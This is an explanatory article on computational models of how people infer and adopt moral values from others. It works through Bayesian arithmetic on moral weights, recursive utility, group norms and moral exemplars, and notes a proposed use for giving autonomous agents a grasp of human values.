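# Computational models of moral learning from other people, and their use in autonomous agents

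## What does it mean to learn moral values from other people?

Moral learning is the process by which people come to hold views about right and wrong, including how much they owe to relatives, friends, strangers and themselves. Psychologists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of one part of this process, in which a learner works out what other people value by watching and listening to them, and may come to share those values. The best-known models treat a person's values as a set of numbers for how much each consideration counts in a choice, and estimate the numbers from what the person does, approves of and punishes. Researchers have proposed using the same calculations to give autonomous agents, such as self-driving cars, some grasp of human values.

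A child watches her father spend a Saturday carrying a cousin's furniture up the stairs. A week later, a new neighbour asks for the same help, and he says no. What she saw is consistent with several conclusions. He may only be fond of this cousin, or he may put family before strangers, in which case she can already guess what he would do for an aunt she has never met. She might go further and decide that everyone around her puts family first, or that everyone should. But his choices may not reflect any of this. His back could have hurt the second time, or the cousin could have once helped him move.

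### The learning problem

In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) describe why moral values are hard to learn from other people. Adults rarely teach young children abstract moral principles explicitly. Children mostly see particular decisions about particular people, which reflect the adults' values indirectly and with considerable noise. Yet the values a child learns must apply to people she has never met and situations that nobody she knows has faced. She also sees far more of her own family and group than of anyone else, so her sample is unrepresentative.

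Linguists see a similar gap in grammar, where children master general rules after hearing a limited set of sentences, and call it the poverty of the stimulus. The gap may be wider in morals, because nothing in the raw observations is labelled as moral. Kleiman-Weiner, in *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, traces this point to the philosopher David Hume, since we cannot see virtue or smell evil. The learner therefore has to add an assumption, which in these models is that people act for reasons that carry over from one case to the next.

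Some moral capacities are probably inborn, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues take a basic readiness to care about others to be universal. But societies disagree about how much each person's interests count, so that hiring a brother is corruption in some and a duty in others. In *When development constricts our moral circle*, Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) review a study in which five- to ten-year-olds in five countries heard about a child who had fallen or was hungry, with a parent, a friend or a stranger standing by. In every country, the youngest children tended to say that whoever was there had to help. In Germany and the United States, older children confined the duty to parents. In India and Japan they generally did not, and in Uganda older children were even more likely than younger ones to say that friends and strangers must help. These differences are hard to explain by a fixed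 biological timetable, though they don't show what the children were learning from.

Even within one society, the lesson to learn is not always simple. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, asked American adults to rate people in stories much like the one above. On a seven-point scale of moral goodness, someone who helped a stranger scored slightly higher than someone who helped a relative (6.27 against 6.07). When both needed help and the person could choose only one, choosing the relative scored higher (5.35 against 4.91). But for people in roles that demand impartiality, such as a professor helping new students, choosing the stranger scored higher. So a child who has learned only that her father helps family more would misjudge him when he has to grade a nephew's exam.

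### Weights, choices and beliefs

A few definitions make the problem precise enough to compute. A *moral dilemma* is a choice in which every option sacrifices something of moral importance. The father faces a mild one. If he says yes, his family loses his Saturday, and if he says no, the neighbour struggles alone. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that a chooser can rank the options and measure the trade-offs between them. The number can reflect knowledge, liberty or anything else that makes a life go well, not only pleasure. A *moral principle*, in these models, is an abstract relation or feature, such as being kin or being a child, that counts in a moral choice. A *moral weight* is a number that measures how much that principle matters to a given person.

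Suppose a day of carrying furniture lowers the father's welfare by 2 units and raises the welfare of whomever he helps by 5. (These figures are invented, and the 2017 equations have more terms.) If he weights a relative's welfare at 0.6, helping the cousin has a utility of 0.6 × 5 − 2 = 1. If he weights a stranger's welfare at 0.2, helping the neighbour has a utility of 0.2 × 5 − 2 = −1. Refusing has a utility of 0 in both cases.

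People do not always take the option with the highest utility. They get tired, they make mistakes, and the observer may have misjudged the costs. The models therefore use a *softmax choice rule*, a formula that turns utilities into probabilities so that people choose better options more often but not always. It raises the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each option's utility and divides by the total:

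P(help cousin) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72 / 3.72 ≈ 0.73

P(help neighbour) = e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁰) = 0.37 / 1.37 ≈ 0.27

This father helps a cousin about three times in four and a stranger about one time in four. A multiplier on the utilities sets how consistent his choices are. He chooses at random when it is zero and helps the cousin more than 99% of the time when it is five.

The child has to use the rule in reverse, inferring the weights from the choice. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that her father has the family-first weights just given or that he is impartial and gives everyone's welfare a weight of 0.4. These starting probabilities are her *prior*. For an impartial father, the value of helping is 0.4 × 5 − 2 = 0, so he would say yes to anybody half the time. He would therefore help the cousin and refuse the neighbour with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while a family-first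 father would do so with probability 0.73 × 0.73 ≈ 0.53. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Her updated probability that he puts family first, the *posterior*, is 0.53 / (0.53 + 0.25), or about 68%.

That is a modest shift from 50%, which seems right for two Saturdays. Two more pairs of the same kind would take her to 91%. The result also depends heavily on the starting belief, so two careful observers can watch the same act and form different opinions of the person. A child who began 90% sure that her father was impartial would put the family-first view at only 19% after the first pair.

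### Four kinds of evidence

The father's choices are evidence about values because he gave something up to make them, though they are ambiguous for the reasons already given. Punishing someone else is also such a choice. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) invented societies with unfamiliar acts, such as "daxing". They measured priors and posteriors directly by asking people how wrong the act was and what motives the authority had, both before and after they learned how the authority responded. In the first study, with 358 participants, punishment made an act seem more wrong, but much less so when participants were told that the authority did not particularly care about justice. When participants already believed the act was harmless, punishing it made the authority look biased. Observers updated their beliefs about the act and the punisher together,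 so a learner who treats every punishment as a plain report about right and wrong discards information.

A stated judgment such as "Family comes first!" covers every relative at once, which no single choice can do. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that a learner could treat such a remark as a constraint on the ordering of weights, with kin above the rest. The constraint doesn't specify how far above, and what people declare can be more consistent than how they act. Much of the relevant talk is also less explicit. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* examines everyday exchanges between children and caretakers, including phrases like "let me help you up", and trains models with no built-in moral knowledge on these exchanges to test how well the models can judge new cases, such as looking after a pet.

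People also teach values by praising or punishing the learner. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that people use this feedback to communicate, rather than simply as a reward like food for a rat pressing a lever. In one of their examples, a mentor praises Allen for writing short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates and the mentor stops reading his work, he keeps writing that way because he now likes it. He took the praise as a message about good writing, whereas a learner who only wanted praise would have stopped when it ended. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, showed a simulated learner doing just that. A standard reward-seeking program learned to reach a green square while a simulated caregiver rewarded it for doing so, but its performance fell rapidly to zero when the caregiver left after 6,000 rounds. People can also use praise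 and blame to work out what someone must have done, as Davis, Allen and colleagues (2025) found in *Inference from social evaluation*.

Finally, a learner can see how her own actions turn out. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave people 13 realistic dilemmas, each with one option that followed a moral rule and one favored by weighing costs against benefits. After each choice, participants read what happened next, but nobody praised them, corrected them or set an example. For a randomly chosen half, the cost–benefit option always ended well, and in the first experiment the share choosing it rose from 52% on the first dilemma to 68% on the last. For the others, the rule-following option always ended well, and the share choosing the cost–benefit option fell from 56% to 44%.

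*Social feedback* is information about values that comes from other people's choices, judgments, praise, blame or punishment. It does not include the consequences of one's own acts, even when those consequences happen to other people. The two can be hard to separate. If a girl pushes a friend out of the sandbox and the friend cries, she may learn from the consequence that pushing hurts, or she may take the tears as a reproach, which is social feedback. Quite possibly she does both. A change in someone's moral choices is therefore not enough to show that the person learned from other people, which matters when testing the models.

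### Inferring and adopting, describing and justifying

Inferring a person's values and adopting them are separate steps. A child may become quite certain that her father puts family first, and still resolve never to be like him. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, the learner first estimates other people's weights and then sets her own.

Experimenters can also measure the steps separately. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. Participants first played for themselves. They then accepted or refused offers on behalf of a "Teacher", learning after each decision what the Teacher would have wanted, and finally played for themselves again. Some had a Teacher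 who disliked unfair offers even when they favoured the Teacher, an unusual preference that costs money to act on. The middle stage tests whether participants learned the Teacher's preference, and the last stage tests whether they adopted it. These participants partly adopted it. When they played for themselves again, their refusals of offers that favoured them rose by 10 to 15 percentage points more than those of participants whose Teacher was willing to accept such offers.

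A person can also go along with others for the moment without changing her mind. *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection* (Calcott and Cushman, 2025) compared a model in which other people's judgments influence only the current choice with one in which they change the values behind it. The second model fitted better because the changes persisted. A single answer that matches the group's could come from either process, so telling them apart requires a later choice made without the group.

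The other distinction is between describing values and justifying them. The father's weights of 0.6 for kin and 0.2 for strangers describe his values, but they don't establish whether he is right to hold them. Many philosophers think psychology alone cannot settle that question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* sets out their argument that a moral "ought" cannot be derived from a psychological "is". Children seem to partly understand the difference. They expect friends and relatives to help more than strangers do, according to research summarised in *The Development of Gender Stereotypes About Service*, yet the youngest children in the five-country study said that strangers had to help too.

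Learning well does not guarantee good values. Greene (2017), a psychologist, argues that even very sophisticated learning processes can leave people with systematically misguided moral intuitions. The 2017 theory explicitly allows for this. Even if a learner infers the values of someone she admires perfectly, she may take on impartial values if that person is a moral exemplar, or narrow her concern to her own group if that person is a demagogue.

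### The 2017 theory and the 2018 application

The theory appeared in a special issue of the journal *Cognition*, whose introduction, *Moral learning* (2017), argued that research on the mechanisms of moral judgment had overshadowed the question of how people learn to make such judgments. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to explain how a child uses scattered observations to form values that apply to strangers and new situations, and how a society's values can shift over a few generations. They simulated a small artificial society to show what the theory implies, but did not test the theory on children. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied the framework to real answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare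 when its brakes fail. They wanted to estimate a person's weights, and the average weights of the person's group, from a handful of responses.

One reason to expect a machine to learn moral values the way people do is that the theory was already close to being a program. Kleiman-Weiner's stated method is to explain human social intelligence by asking what it would take to recreate it in a machine. Kim and colleagues added two practical reasons. Deep learning systems at the time often needed millions of labelled examples, and their decisions were hard to explain, whereas people learn from a few noisy examples and can give reasons for their decisions. A model with a short list of named weights was expected to need less data, and anyone could read the weights and object to them.

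The 2017 paper ends with a similar proposal to give the machine a broad set of abstract principles and let it learn the weights from the people it observes or deals with. How much structure to build in is a judgment call. With too little, the machine learns slowly and generalises badly, and with too much, it cannot represent the variety of values people hold. This is mainly an argument that a machine could *infer* values well. Whether it should act on them is a separate question, which is harder when the machine has learned from people who disagree. Kim and colleagues say they left out how to combine many people's weights into one decision.

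## How can concern for others be written as a utility function and inferred from behaviour?

Two weights, one for relatives and one for strangers, were enough to describe the father who carried his cousin's furniture. Most relationships are harder to classify, since a cousin may also be a business partner, and a neighbour may belong to the same church or have lent a ladder. In their 2017 theory, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues build the weight on each person from a short list of relationships, so one set of numbers covers a sister, a colleague and a stranger.

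### Own welfare and other people's

The theory starts with welfare, written R(Ann), a number for how well Ann fares in a given outcome, as she experiences it. A chooser who cares only about her own R has a "level-0" utility function. She never gives up any of her own welfare for anyone else, and she has no basis for choosing between two other people when the choice doesn't affect her.

The level-1 function adds everyone else's level-0 utility:

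U = (1 − γ) × R(self) + γ × [α(Ann) × R(Ann) + α(Ben) × R(Ben) + …]

Here γ (gamma), which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much the chooser cares about other people in general, and α (alpha) sets how much she cares about each one. Her utility function is a *recursive utility* because it contains other people's utilities as terms. At level 1 the recursion is shallow, because the other people's utilities are just their own welfare. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues connect recursive utility to the version of the Golden Rule that tells us to treat others as they would wish to be treated.

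### Six principles

The theory derives α from six moral principles, because if every acquaintance had a separate α, we couldn't use how the father treats one cousin to predict how he would treat the next. Each principle is a relationship that either holds between two people or doesn't, and each has a weight. The table gives two invented sets of weights used below.

| Principle | Holds between the chooser and… | Can an onlooker see it? | Family-first weights | Impartial weights |
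|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | herself | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kin | her relatives | Yes | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| In-group | members of her group | Yes | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| All people | everyone but herself | Yes | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Direct reciprocity | particular people she cooperates with | No | 0.03 | 0 |
| Indirect reciprocity | fellow members of a wider cooperative community | No | 0.02 | 0 |

The in-group can be any affiliation that a culture treats as morally relevant, such as nationality, religion or ethnicity. Direct reciprocity covers particular friends and neighbours but not necessarily their friends, who may be strangers to the chooser. Indirect reciprocity links every member of the cooperative community to every other member. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that people do not plan for the later consequences of their choices, so if the father helps a neighbour in the hope of borrowing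 the ladder again, the reciprocity weights have to account for that motive.

A person's α is the sum of the weights of all the principles that apply to them. For a sister in the same group, these are the kin, in-group and all-people weights. The formula can also include an *attachment*, which is how much the chooser cares about one particular person beyond what her principles imply. Attachments are zero in the examples here, and they matter more when learners set their own values. The self weight enters separately, as 1 − γ.

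The six weights are positive and add up to one, so a self weight of 0.5 leaves 0.5 for the other five principles combined. γ reduces this to 0.25, so even a person who falls under all five counts for at most 0.25, against 0.5 for the chooser. Unless there is an attachment, a chooser can value somebody else as much as herself only if her self weight is about 0.38 or lower.

### A worked example

Suppose helping lowers the helper's welfare by 2 units and raises the recipient's by 10. The helper has the family-first weights. For a sister in the same group, with no reciprocal relationship, α is 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.45. For a stranger from another group, α is only the all-people weight of 0.05.

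U(help sister) = 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0.45 × 10 = 1.25

U(help stranger) = 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0.05 × 10 = −0.75

Doing nothing scores 0. With a sensitivity of 1, the softmax choice rule gives a 78% chance of helping the sister and a 32% chance of helping the stranger.

The same weights apply to quite different choices. If help works only half the time, its expected benefit halves, the utility of helping the sister falls to 0.125, and the chance that the chooser helps her drops to 53%. If the chooser has 10 units to give away at no cost to herself, she gives them to her sister 88% of the time and to the stranger 12%. Because 0.45 is nine times 0.05, she is indifferent between 10 units for her sister and 10 units for each of nine strangers. The function always implies a constant rate of trade-off between relatives and strangers, but whether anyone has such a rate is an empirical question.

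### From the choice back to the weights

Suppose a learner sees someone help the stranger but doesn't know this person's weights. To keep the arithmetic short, assume she considers only the two sets in the table and starts with even odds. An impartial person gives the stranger an α of 0.4, so helping scores 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 1 and happens 73.1% of the time. A family-first person helps 32.1% of the time. The posterior probability of the impartial weights is therefore 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.321), or 69.5%.

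Some choices are much more informative than others. If the person had helped her sister instead, the probability of the impartial set would have risen only from 50% to 51%, because an impartial person would help a sister 82% of the time and a family-first person 78%. Refusing the stranger would have lowered it to 28%. The inference also depends heavily on how consistently the learner thinks people act on their values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set the sensitivity to 5 in their simulations, and at that setting a single act of helping the stranger raises the probability of the impartial set to 98%. A learner who overestimates people's consistency will draw conclusions about them from too little evidence.

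Real weights can take any value, so a learner has to compare far more than two candidates. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, describe a simple method. Their observer starts with a bell-shaped prior for each parameter of another person's utility function and divides the range of possible values into a grid. After each choice, the observer applies Bayes' rule at every grid point and uses the posterior as the prior for the next choice. The grid grows quickly with the number of parameters, reaching 531,441 points with nine values for each of six parameters. For their larger models, Stanley and colleagues switched to a much smaller sample of weighted points, which gave nearly the same answers in tests on simulated data (correlations above 0.993).

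More computation doesn't help if the utility function leaves out the motive that produced the choice. Stanley and colleagues study choices between two fixed splits of payoffs, and their function has separate terms for disliking being behind and disliking being ahead. Suppose a chooser turns down 5 for herself and 1 for the other player, and takes 4 each. She may care about the other player, or she may just dislike being ahead. A choice between 3 each and 3 for herself with 5 for the other helps to tell these apart, since anyone who cares about the other player's payoff prefers the unequal split, and anyone who mainly dislikes gaps prefers the equal one. The 2017 function has no term for gaps. A learner who used it would probably mistake a taste for equality for concern about the recipient. Partly for this reason, Stanley and colleagues searched 526 candidate functions before settling on one.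 (In their data, most people did put positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but about nine times less than on their own.)

The 2017 learner also knows how much each outcome is worth to everyone involved, which an onlooker often does not. A man who cooks for his friends every Friday may care about them, or he may love cooking. Seeing him with different guests helps an onlooker tell which. If he makes the same elaborate dish for guests who'd rather have a sandwich, he probably just loves cooking. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, proved a formal version of this idea. In their model, each agent maximises its own reward plus an altruism level times the average reward of the others, and an observer knows neither the rewards nor the altruism levels. The observer can recover every altruism level exactly, and the rewards up to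 a constant, by watching each agent in two groups that differ enough in how the other members affect what happens. The proof assumes that the agents' behaviour has settled into a noisy equilibrium.

Villin and Dimitrakakis also tested the idea in simulated games. With the same amount of data, their best method had an altruism error of 0.024 when it saw several groups and 0.352 when it saw only one, compared with 1 for random guessing. Another of their methods did fairly well from a single group in three-player games but was less reliable with four players. The theorem does not carry over directly to the six principles, because it assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone. If concern depends on the relationship, an agent's altruism weights also change when it is placed with different people. Still, the result suggests that watching people in different groups can matter as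 much as watching them for longer.

### Relationships the learner cannot see

An onlooker in the 2017 model knows who is related to whom and who belongs to which group, but must infer the two kinds of reciprocity from behaviour, which creates another ambiguity. A third invented person has weights of 0.5 on self, 0.35 on direct reciprocity, and 0.05 each on kin, in-group and all people. If the out-group "stranger" is her friend, her α for him is 0.40, the same as an impartial person's. The onlooker could not distinguish her from an impartial person by watching any number of her choices about him, but could by watching how she treats other members of his group, because she would help an unknown one only 32% of the time. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention a familiar excuse of this form, in which someone points to a few black friends as proof of not being racist.

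The learner therefore infers friendships, community membership and weights together, looking for the combination that best explains what she has seen. Her prior favours few direct friendships, but the article and Kleiman-Weiner's thesis both print its formula without the minus sign that their description requires. With the sign restored and the setting used in the simulations, each additional friendship multiplies the prior probability by about 0.14, because the formula counts every friendship twice, once for each friend. For indirect reciprocity, the prior gives each person an even chance of belonging to the cooperative community. Among 20 people there are 190 possible friendships but only 20 memberships to infer, which may explain why the simulated learner worked out the community quickly and was slower and less accurate about friendships.

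Fixed relationships of this kind leave out how friendships start and end. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, replaced them with a belief that changes during the interaction. Their simulated agent counts its own payoff in full, and counts anyone else's in proportion to its belief, B, that the other agent has the same utility function:

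U = R(self) + B(Ann has my utility function) × R(Ann) + …

Suppose giving lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises Ann's by 3. The agent then gives whenever B is above one third. B starts at one half, so the agent gives at first. If Ann keeps everything on her turn, B falls and the agent stops giving. But if Ann was responding to an earlier refusal, her own refusal is much weaker evidence about her, since an agent with the same utility function might have done the same. To tell these cases apart, the agent has to track what Ann believes about it, which it does by working out what anyone would conclude from the events they both saw.

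This one formula produces direct reciprocity when the agent learns from its own dealings, and indirect reciprocity when it learns by watching others. The agent has no concern for kin as such, or for people it believes to be different from itself. So the formula is a better account of where reciprocity could come from, but it does not replace the six principles.

People also infer relationships from acts other than helping. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, had people read short stories in which, for example, two people at a food truck bite from the same burrito. Readers took this as evidence that the two were close, but as weaker evidence when the pair badly wanted the food or when a knife was hard to get, since either would explain the sharing. Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, the model that best matched people's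 inferences treated closeness as lowering the discomfort of intimate acts, which is different from caring about the other person's welfare. Two coworkers may care strongly about each other's success and still not want to share a fork. A learner who knows only the six principles could not use the shared burrito as evidence of closeness, though a child presumably can.

### Learning about a person and a group together

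So far the learner has studied one person at a time. With a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, she infers each individual's values and the distribution of values in the group together, so that each estimate informs the other. In the 2017 version, each person's six weights vary around a *group norm*, the average of the weights in that person's group. The learner estimates this norm from the members she has watched and uses it as a starting point for members she has barely seen.

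A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. A learner believes that kin weights in a village average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05. She has seen a few choices by one villager, and taken alone they suggest a kin weight of 0.10, give or take 0.10. The standard way to combine two such estimates is to weight each by its precision (one over its squared uncertainty):

(0.30 × 400 + 0.10 × 100) / (400 + 100) = 0.26

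Her best guess stays close to the village norm. Once she has seen enough of this villager to narrow the uncertainty to 0.025, the precision of the individual evidence rises from 100 to 1,600, and the estimate drops to 0.14. His choices also pull her estimate of the norm down a little. (In the full model the arithmetic is messier, since the evidence arrives as softmax choices and the weights must add up to one.)

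This is efficient, but it is also a kind of stereotyping. Until the learner has many observations of an unusual person, its estimate of them will be too close to the group norm. The size of this error depends on how much variation the learner assumes within groups. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fixed that amount in advance at the same value for every group. They also let the weights vary independently, so their learner cannot detect whether people who put kin first also tend to put their group first. They regard these choices as provisional. A learner could instead assume one norm for all of humanity, or separate group norms that vary around a universal one. Kim and colleagues kept the hierarchical structure in their 2018 model.

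### Twenty simulated people

To test the inference, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 people. Each person had one relative and belonged to one of two equal groups. The learner watched two kinds of decision. In one, a person could accept a loss to give someone else a larger benefit. In the other, a person with nothing at stake chose which of two others would receive a benefit. The program drew new amounts each time, with an average loss of 10, so no decision repeated exactly.

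Some of the observations represented moral judgments instead of actions, but the program generated both with the same softmax formula. The simulated people therefore say what is right as often as they do it, which makes the learner's task considerably easier.

The learner's sample was badly skewed, as a child's would be, because most of what she saw came from two relatives and the rest of their group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues show her best estimates improving from 500 to 1,000 to 2,000 observations. She quickly learned the weights of her relatives and her own group but remained quite uncertain about the ten people in the other group.

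This is good evidence that the calculation can recover weights from a skewed sample when its assumptions hold. The simulation was built to satisfy them: the simulated people chose by the learner's own formula, and she knew the payoffs, family ties and group memberships. It provides little evidence about how well she would do with people who had a seventh principle. It also provides little evidence about whether children do anything similar, which would have to be tested in experiments. I'd also be careful with the word "sparse".

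 Five hundred observations come to an average of 25 per person, and far more for the relatives she watched most.

### Why a few principles are faster to learn

In a society of 20 people, a learner who estimated a separate α for every pair would need 380 numbers, one for each person's concern for each of the other 19. If she instead estimated six weights per person that must add up to one, she would need 100, because the sixth weight follows from the other five. With 1,000 people, she would need 999,000 numbers for the pairs or 5,000 for the weights.

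How a learner handles a new person matters more than how many numbers she has to learn. If she learns separate numbers, she has to start from nothing with the newcomer, and may never see the father deal with this person. If she learns principles, she only has to find out that the newcomer is his aunt, because she has already learned about the kin weight from watching him with other relatives and, through the group norm, from watching other families. Researchers in this tradition use the term "blessing of abstraction" to mean that general knowledge can be learned sooner than knowledge of particulars.

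Having to infer hidden friendships reduces the saving. Among 1,000 people there are 499,500 possible friendships, and the learner has to rely on her assumption that most of them do not exist. The argument also depends on the learner having roughly the right principles. If the father favours musicians, a learner without a principle for that will adjust the weights she does have to explain his choices, and make confident mistakes about his other relatives and neighbours. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue for the advantage from the structure of the problem. Their simulations do not compare the two kinds of learner, so the size of the advantage in practice is still unknown.

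### Caring about what others care about

The level-1 function includes other people's own welfare but not their concern for others. In an appendix, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues extend it to higher levels, where each level applies the same formula to the utilities from the level below. At level 2, a brother values his sister's level-1 utility, which includes her concern for her friends.

Suppose everyone has a self weight of 0.5, the sister gives her best friend an α of 0.4, and the friend is an out-group stranger to the brother. At level 1, the friend's welfare has a weight of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 in the brother's utility. If level 2 uses the same γ of 0.5, the weight rises to 0.07, and 0.045 of that comes through his sister. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that γ could shrink at each level, so that the concerns of friends of friends of friends soon stop mattering. Including indirect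 concern seems true to life, but it makes inference harder, since a kindness to the friend could reflect concern for either woman.

### A penalty for forbidden acts

Everything up to this point depends on outcomes. Many people also object to certain acts, such as lying or breaking a promise, even when the results are good. The same appendix adds a penalty to the level-0 function:

U⁰ = R(self) − δ × D(act)

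D measures how far the act breaks a rule that the person cares about, and δ (delta) sets the weight of rules relative to outcomes. The rule may concern intentions as well as behaviour, as in the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects but forbids them as means.

If helping the sister in the worked example requires a lie, with D = 1 and δ = 3, the utility of helping falls from 1.25 to 0.5 × (−2 − 3) + 0.5 × 0.45 × 10 = −0.25, and the chance of helping falls from 78% to 44%. The penalty is part of the level-0 function, so it also passes through the recursion. If the sister objects to lies as strongly as her sibling does, the lie lowers her utility too, from 10 to 7, and the chance of helping drops to 28%. People in this model respect the scruples of those they care about, an attractive feature that a simple list of forbidden acts would lack.

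But a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. If only the helper minds lying, the lie becomes more likely than not once the sister's gain exceeds about 11 units. An absolute ban on lying would need an infinite δ.

Economists have arrived at a similar form. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) discusses a utility function that adds the value of a person's monetary payoff to a weighted term for how well the act fits that person's own norms. It describes this function as more successful than those based on social norms or on preferences over payoffs, but only as a first candidate. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) gives a reason to include a term for personal norms. If people cared only about who ends up with what, different kinds of prosocial behaviour should be correlated across people, but in experiments some are not. One explanation is that people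 disagree about which acts are right, so that one person feels bound to give and another to punish wrongdoers, a difference that a single set of weights on other people's welfare would not capture.

### What the function leaves out

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. R combines everything that makes a life go well into one number, so any good can be traded for any other at some rate. People often act as if some values can't be traded for others. The weights also stay the same across settings. A parent may put her own child first on most days, but as a chaperone on a school trip she owes all the children the same care, and none of the six principles adjusts her weights for that role.

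The function cannot represent merit either. Suppose two neighbours' children paint a fence, one for six hours and the other for one, and the owner has 70 units of welfare to divide between them. Both have the same relationship to him, and therefore the same α. Giving them 60 and 10 scores the same as giving them 35 each, or giving all 70 to the child who did the least. More observations would not help, because the principles depend on people's relationships and not on what they have done. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that rewards and punishments require a notion of proportionality that their representation lacks. A later chapter of Kleiman-Weiner's *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (2018) returns to proportionality, with a model in which people dividing resources also care whether others will judge them to be impartial.

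## How does a learner come to hold and revise values of its own?

The child who saw her father help a cousin and turn down a neighbour may now be fairly sure that he puts family first, but she still has to decide how much weight to give relatives herself. In the theory of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, two motives guide her. She wants values like those of the people she cares about (*external alignment*), and she wants values that fit her feelings about particular people (*internal alignment*). Each motive is a utility function that ranks sets of moral weights instead of actions. The results below come from simulations that use these equations and the same 20 simulated people as before, with no data on human learners or real societies.

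### Averaging the people she values

External alignment scores a candidate set of weights, w, by its distance from other people's weights:

E(w) = −[α(Ann) × D(w, Ann) + α(Ben) × D(w, Ben) + …]

To get D(w, Ann), the learner takes the difference between w and Ann's inferred weight on each of the six principles, squares the differences and adds them up. As before, α(Ann) is how much the learner values Ann, including any attachment. The learner incurs a large penalty for disagreeing with someone she values highly and none for disagreeing with someone she doesn't value.

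Suppose for now that the valuations stay fixed. For each principle, E is highest where its slope is zero, which gives

w = [α(Ann) × w(Ann) + α(Ben) × w(Ben) + …] / [α(Ann) + α(Ben) + …]

So the best weight is an average of other people's weights, with each person counted in proportion to how much the learner values them. If she values her caregiver at 1 and a peer at 0.25, and their in-group weights are 0.6 and 0.1, her own in-group weight will be (1 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1) / 1.25 = 0.5.

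The child averages only because the formula squares the differences. With absolute differences, the best weight would be a weighted median, and she would copy her caregiver's 0.6 exactly, because the caregiver has more than half of the total valuation. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say that they are not committed to squared differences and that their main results do not depend on them. The choice matters for an individual child, though, because it affects whether she blends her parents' and friends' values or takes one person's values whole.

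The learner copies other people's weights rather than their behaviour. Punishment moves her own weights towards the punisher's values only if she cares about the punisher.

Some evidence suggests that people come to treat the concerns of those they care about as moral concerns. Magid and Schulz (2017), in *Moral alchemy*, asked people about behaviours that a loved one cared about more than they did. People rated these behaviours as more morally important than the same behaviours outside a caring relationship, and were more likely to expect third parties to see them as wrong. This is consistent with external alignment, but it concerns the importance of particular behaviours, not the weights people give to relatives or strangers.

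### How new values change whom she learns from

The valuations do not really stay fixed, because they depend partly on the learner's own weights. Suppose the peer belongs to her group and she values him only for that, so the 0.25 was her in-group weight at the start. Her in-group weight is now 0.5, so she values him at 0.5 and he counts twice as much in her average. Since he cares little about the group, the new average is lower, at 0.43. After a few more rounds she settles at about 0.45. (The caregiver stays at 1 throughout.)

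One peer makes little difference, but nine peers like him would bring her down to 0.25. If she then raised a child among nine more such peers, the child would end up at 0.16. A family's unusual values can therefore fade within two generations, even if every child is devoted to her parent.

A stronger attachment slows this down. With nine peers, the learner ends up at 0.14 if her attachment to the caregiver is 0.1, and at 0.45 if it is 10. Kleiman-Weiner simulated attachments of 0.1, 1 and 10 in a society of 20 people who each raised one learner. Learners with an attachment of 10 mostly took on their own caregiver's weights, while those with an attachment of 0.1 ended up close to the average of their group.

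In this model, α measures both how much the learner cares about someone's welfare and how much she learns from that person. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this link a non-trivial claim, and it has obvious exceptions. People can love a brother who cheats without approving of cheating, and they can learn from judges and teachers they have no particular affection for. A more realistic model would probably need separate numbers for affection and moral respect.

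### Moral exemplars

A learner can also form an attachment to someone she has never met. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite Martin Luther King Jr. and Mother Teresa as people whose impartial values others have adopted, beyond just copying particular acts. In their simulations, learners had an attachment of 1 to a caregiver and of 0.1, 1 or 10 to an exemplar who put most weight on all people and on the wider cooperative community. If only these two people counted, the averaging formula would give the exemplar 9%, 50% or 91% of the influence. The simulated learners followed the same pattern, and with an attachment of 10, their weights mostly matched the exemplar's.

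The team also introduced an exemplar into a society that mainly valued kin and in-group, and followed it for several generations. Learners in each generation watched the previous generation, inferred its weights, and set their own. Values shifted at once, and shifted further when the exemplar influenced 75% of people rather than 25%. After that, the shift lasted but did not grow, and it might eventually disappear. But when later generations kept the exemplar's memory alive, as religious communities do with their saints, values kept shifting long after the exemplar's lifetime.

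If learners instead attach themselves to successful or high-status people, those people's values will spread, whether good or bad, much as natural selection spreads traits.

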